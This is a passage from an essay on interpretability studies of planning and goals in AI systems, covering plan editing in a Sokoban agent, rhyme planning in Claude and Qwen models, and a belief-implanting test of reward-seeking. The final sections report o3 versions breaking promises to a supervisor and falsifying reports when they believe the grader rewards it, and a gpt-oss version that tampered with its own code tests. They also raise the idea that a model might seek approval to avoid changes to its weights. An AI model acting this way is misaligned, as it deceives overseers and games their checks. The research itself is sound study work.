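There is less evidence that the network resists reconsidering its plans. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to start on a worse route and then stopped editing. The agent usually found a better plan and followed it. They could make it stick to a particular plan only when the options were equally good. This suggests that the agent keeps choosing the best available route, much as a policy table would, and uses a stored plan only to break ties.

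However, the researchers had edited only the square where the box or agent currently was, and they suspected that other squares still held contradictory information. If those squares held the original plan, the agent may have been returning to it, which would be a sign of commitment. Bush and colleagues didn't settle this, because they repeated part of their edit at every step and so never tested whether the new plan would persist by itself.

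One could replace the whole plan with a slightly worse one and then leave the network alone. An agent with intentions of Bratman's kind should keep the new plan if the loss is small and change it only to avoid a large loss.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one word at a time, but some choose certain words in advance. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit", similar to sparse autoencoder units such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers added a feature for a different word at the line break, the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of 25 poems, and it often changed the rest of the line to fit.

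Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model is planning only if its representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and it must shape the words before it so that the later word fits, which they call backward planning. They say that being able to read a future word from the model's activations isn't enough, because a probe could also predict many future outputs of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such a program needs no plan. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that representation doesn't shape the next word, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

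They tested models from the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model completed "Someone who handles financial records is", where it had to write "an" if the next word was going to be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually wrote "an" when that was correct. Removing the features for the later word made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases they had got wrong.

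These models planned less in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest model used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, though it rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time without any changes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The model mostly retrieved the rhyme as it approached the end of the line, so it planned forwards but not backwards.

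Other studies in 2026 suggest that the answer depends on the model and the test. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and more clearly in larger models. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line-break activations to choose its rhyme. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. The two results are compatible because a model may respond to a signal that researchers add at one position without normally relying on a signal there.

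One of Hanna and Ameisen's comparisons bears on commitment. They stopped steering the models and gave them a second line that had been written for a different rhyme, with its last word missing. The models still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. A person who intends to rhyme would also adapt to an awkward line, but the first line was still in the models' context, so they could have worked out the rhyme again without keeping to an earlier decision. In Claude, the features for "rabbit" were active only at the line break. A transformer doesn't revise its activations at earlier positions as it writes, so a plan stored there persists whether or not anything in the model protects it from reconsideration.

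### Fixing beliefs to find a goal

Researchers can also study a model's goals by controlling its related beliefs. Many language models learn from a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. When the grader rewards what users or developers intend, a model that wants a high score behaves just like one that wants to do what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these goals by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users or developers intend. They implanted the beliefs by training the models on artificial documents, as Slocum and colleagues had done.

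Implanting a belief about the grader alone wasn't enough. A model that learns the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it may have inferred that users like it too. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted that style.

The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader wants programs to build lists in a single expression and that users prefer loops. The other learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the single expression, the gap is

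R(grader wants it, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want it).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI system behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

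They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In choices of coding style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at acting on whatever the documents contained.

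In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader wants the task finished and the leadership wants honesty | Breaks promise if the two preferences are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and the pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report. Training that leads a model to cheat had the same kind of effect. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that had learned to tamper with the tests of its own code.

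Stalnaker's definitions explain why this works. Once the experimenter has set the model's beliefs, a desire to please the grader and a desire to please the leadership lead to different actions, so the action shows which desire is stronger. But this inference assumes that the model acts to satisfy its desires, since an anti-rational planner with the opposite desires would produce the same gap. The method also works only if the models have absorbed the beliefs, and in some tasks the models seldom recalled them. The evidence of change during training comes from a single run.

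The gap could come from a single variable in the late version of o3 that represents the grader's approval and guides many kinds of choice, or from a separate habit for each kind of task. In some examples the model wrote in its reasoning that it would do what the grader rewards, but Højmark and colleagues warn that written reasoning often doesn't match the final action. They also cite a June 2026 Anthropic report on another model, Claude Fable 5. In that report, steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. An experimenter could combine the two methods by implanting opposite beliefs and then checking whether editing that representation closes the gap.

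Even then, we wouldn't know whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to cover both cases. The two goals lead to the same choices while the grader has power over the model, but could lead to different ones once the model believes the grader can no longer affect anything it cares about.
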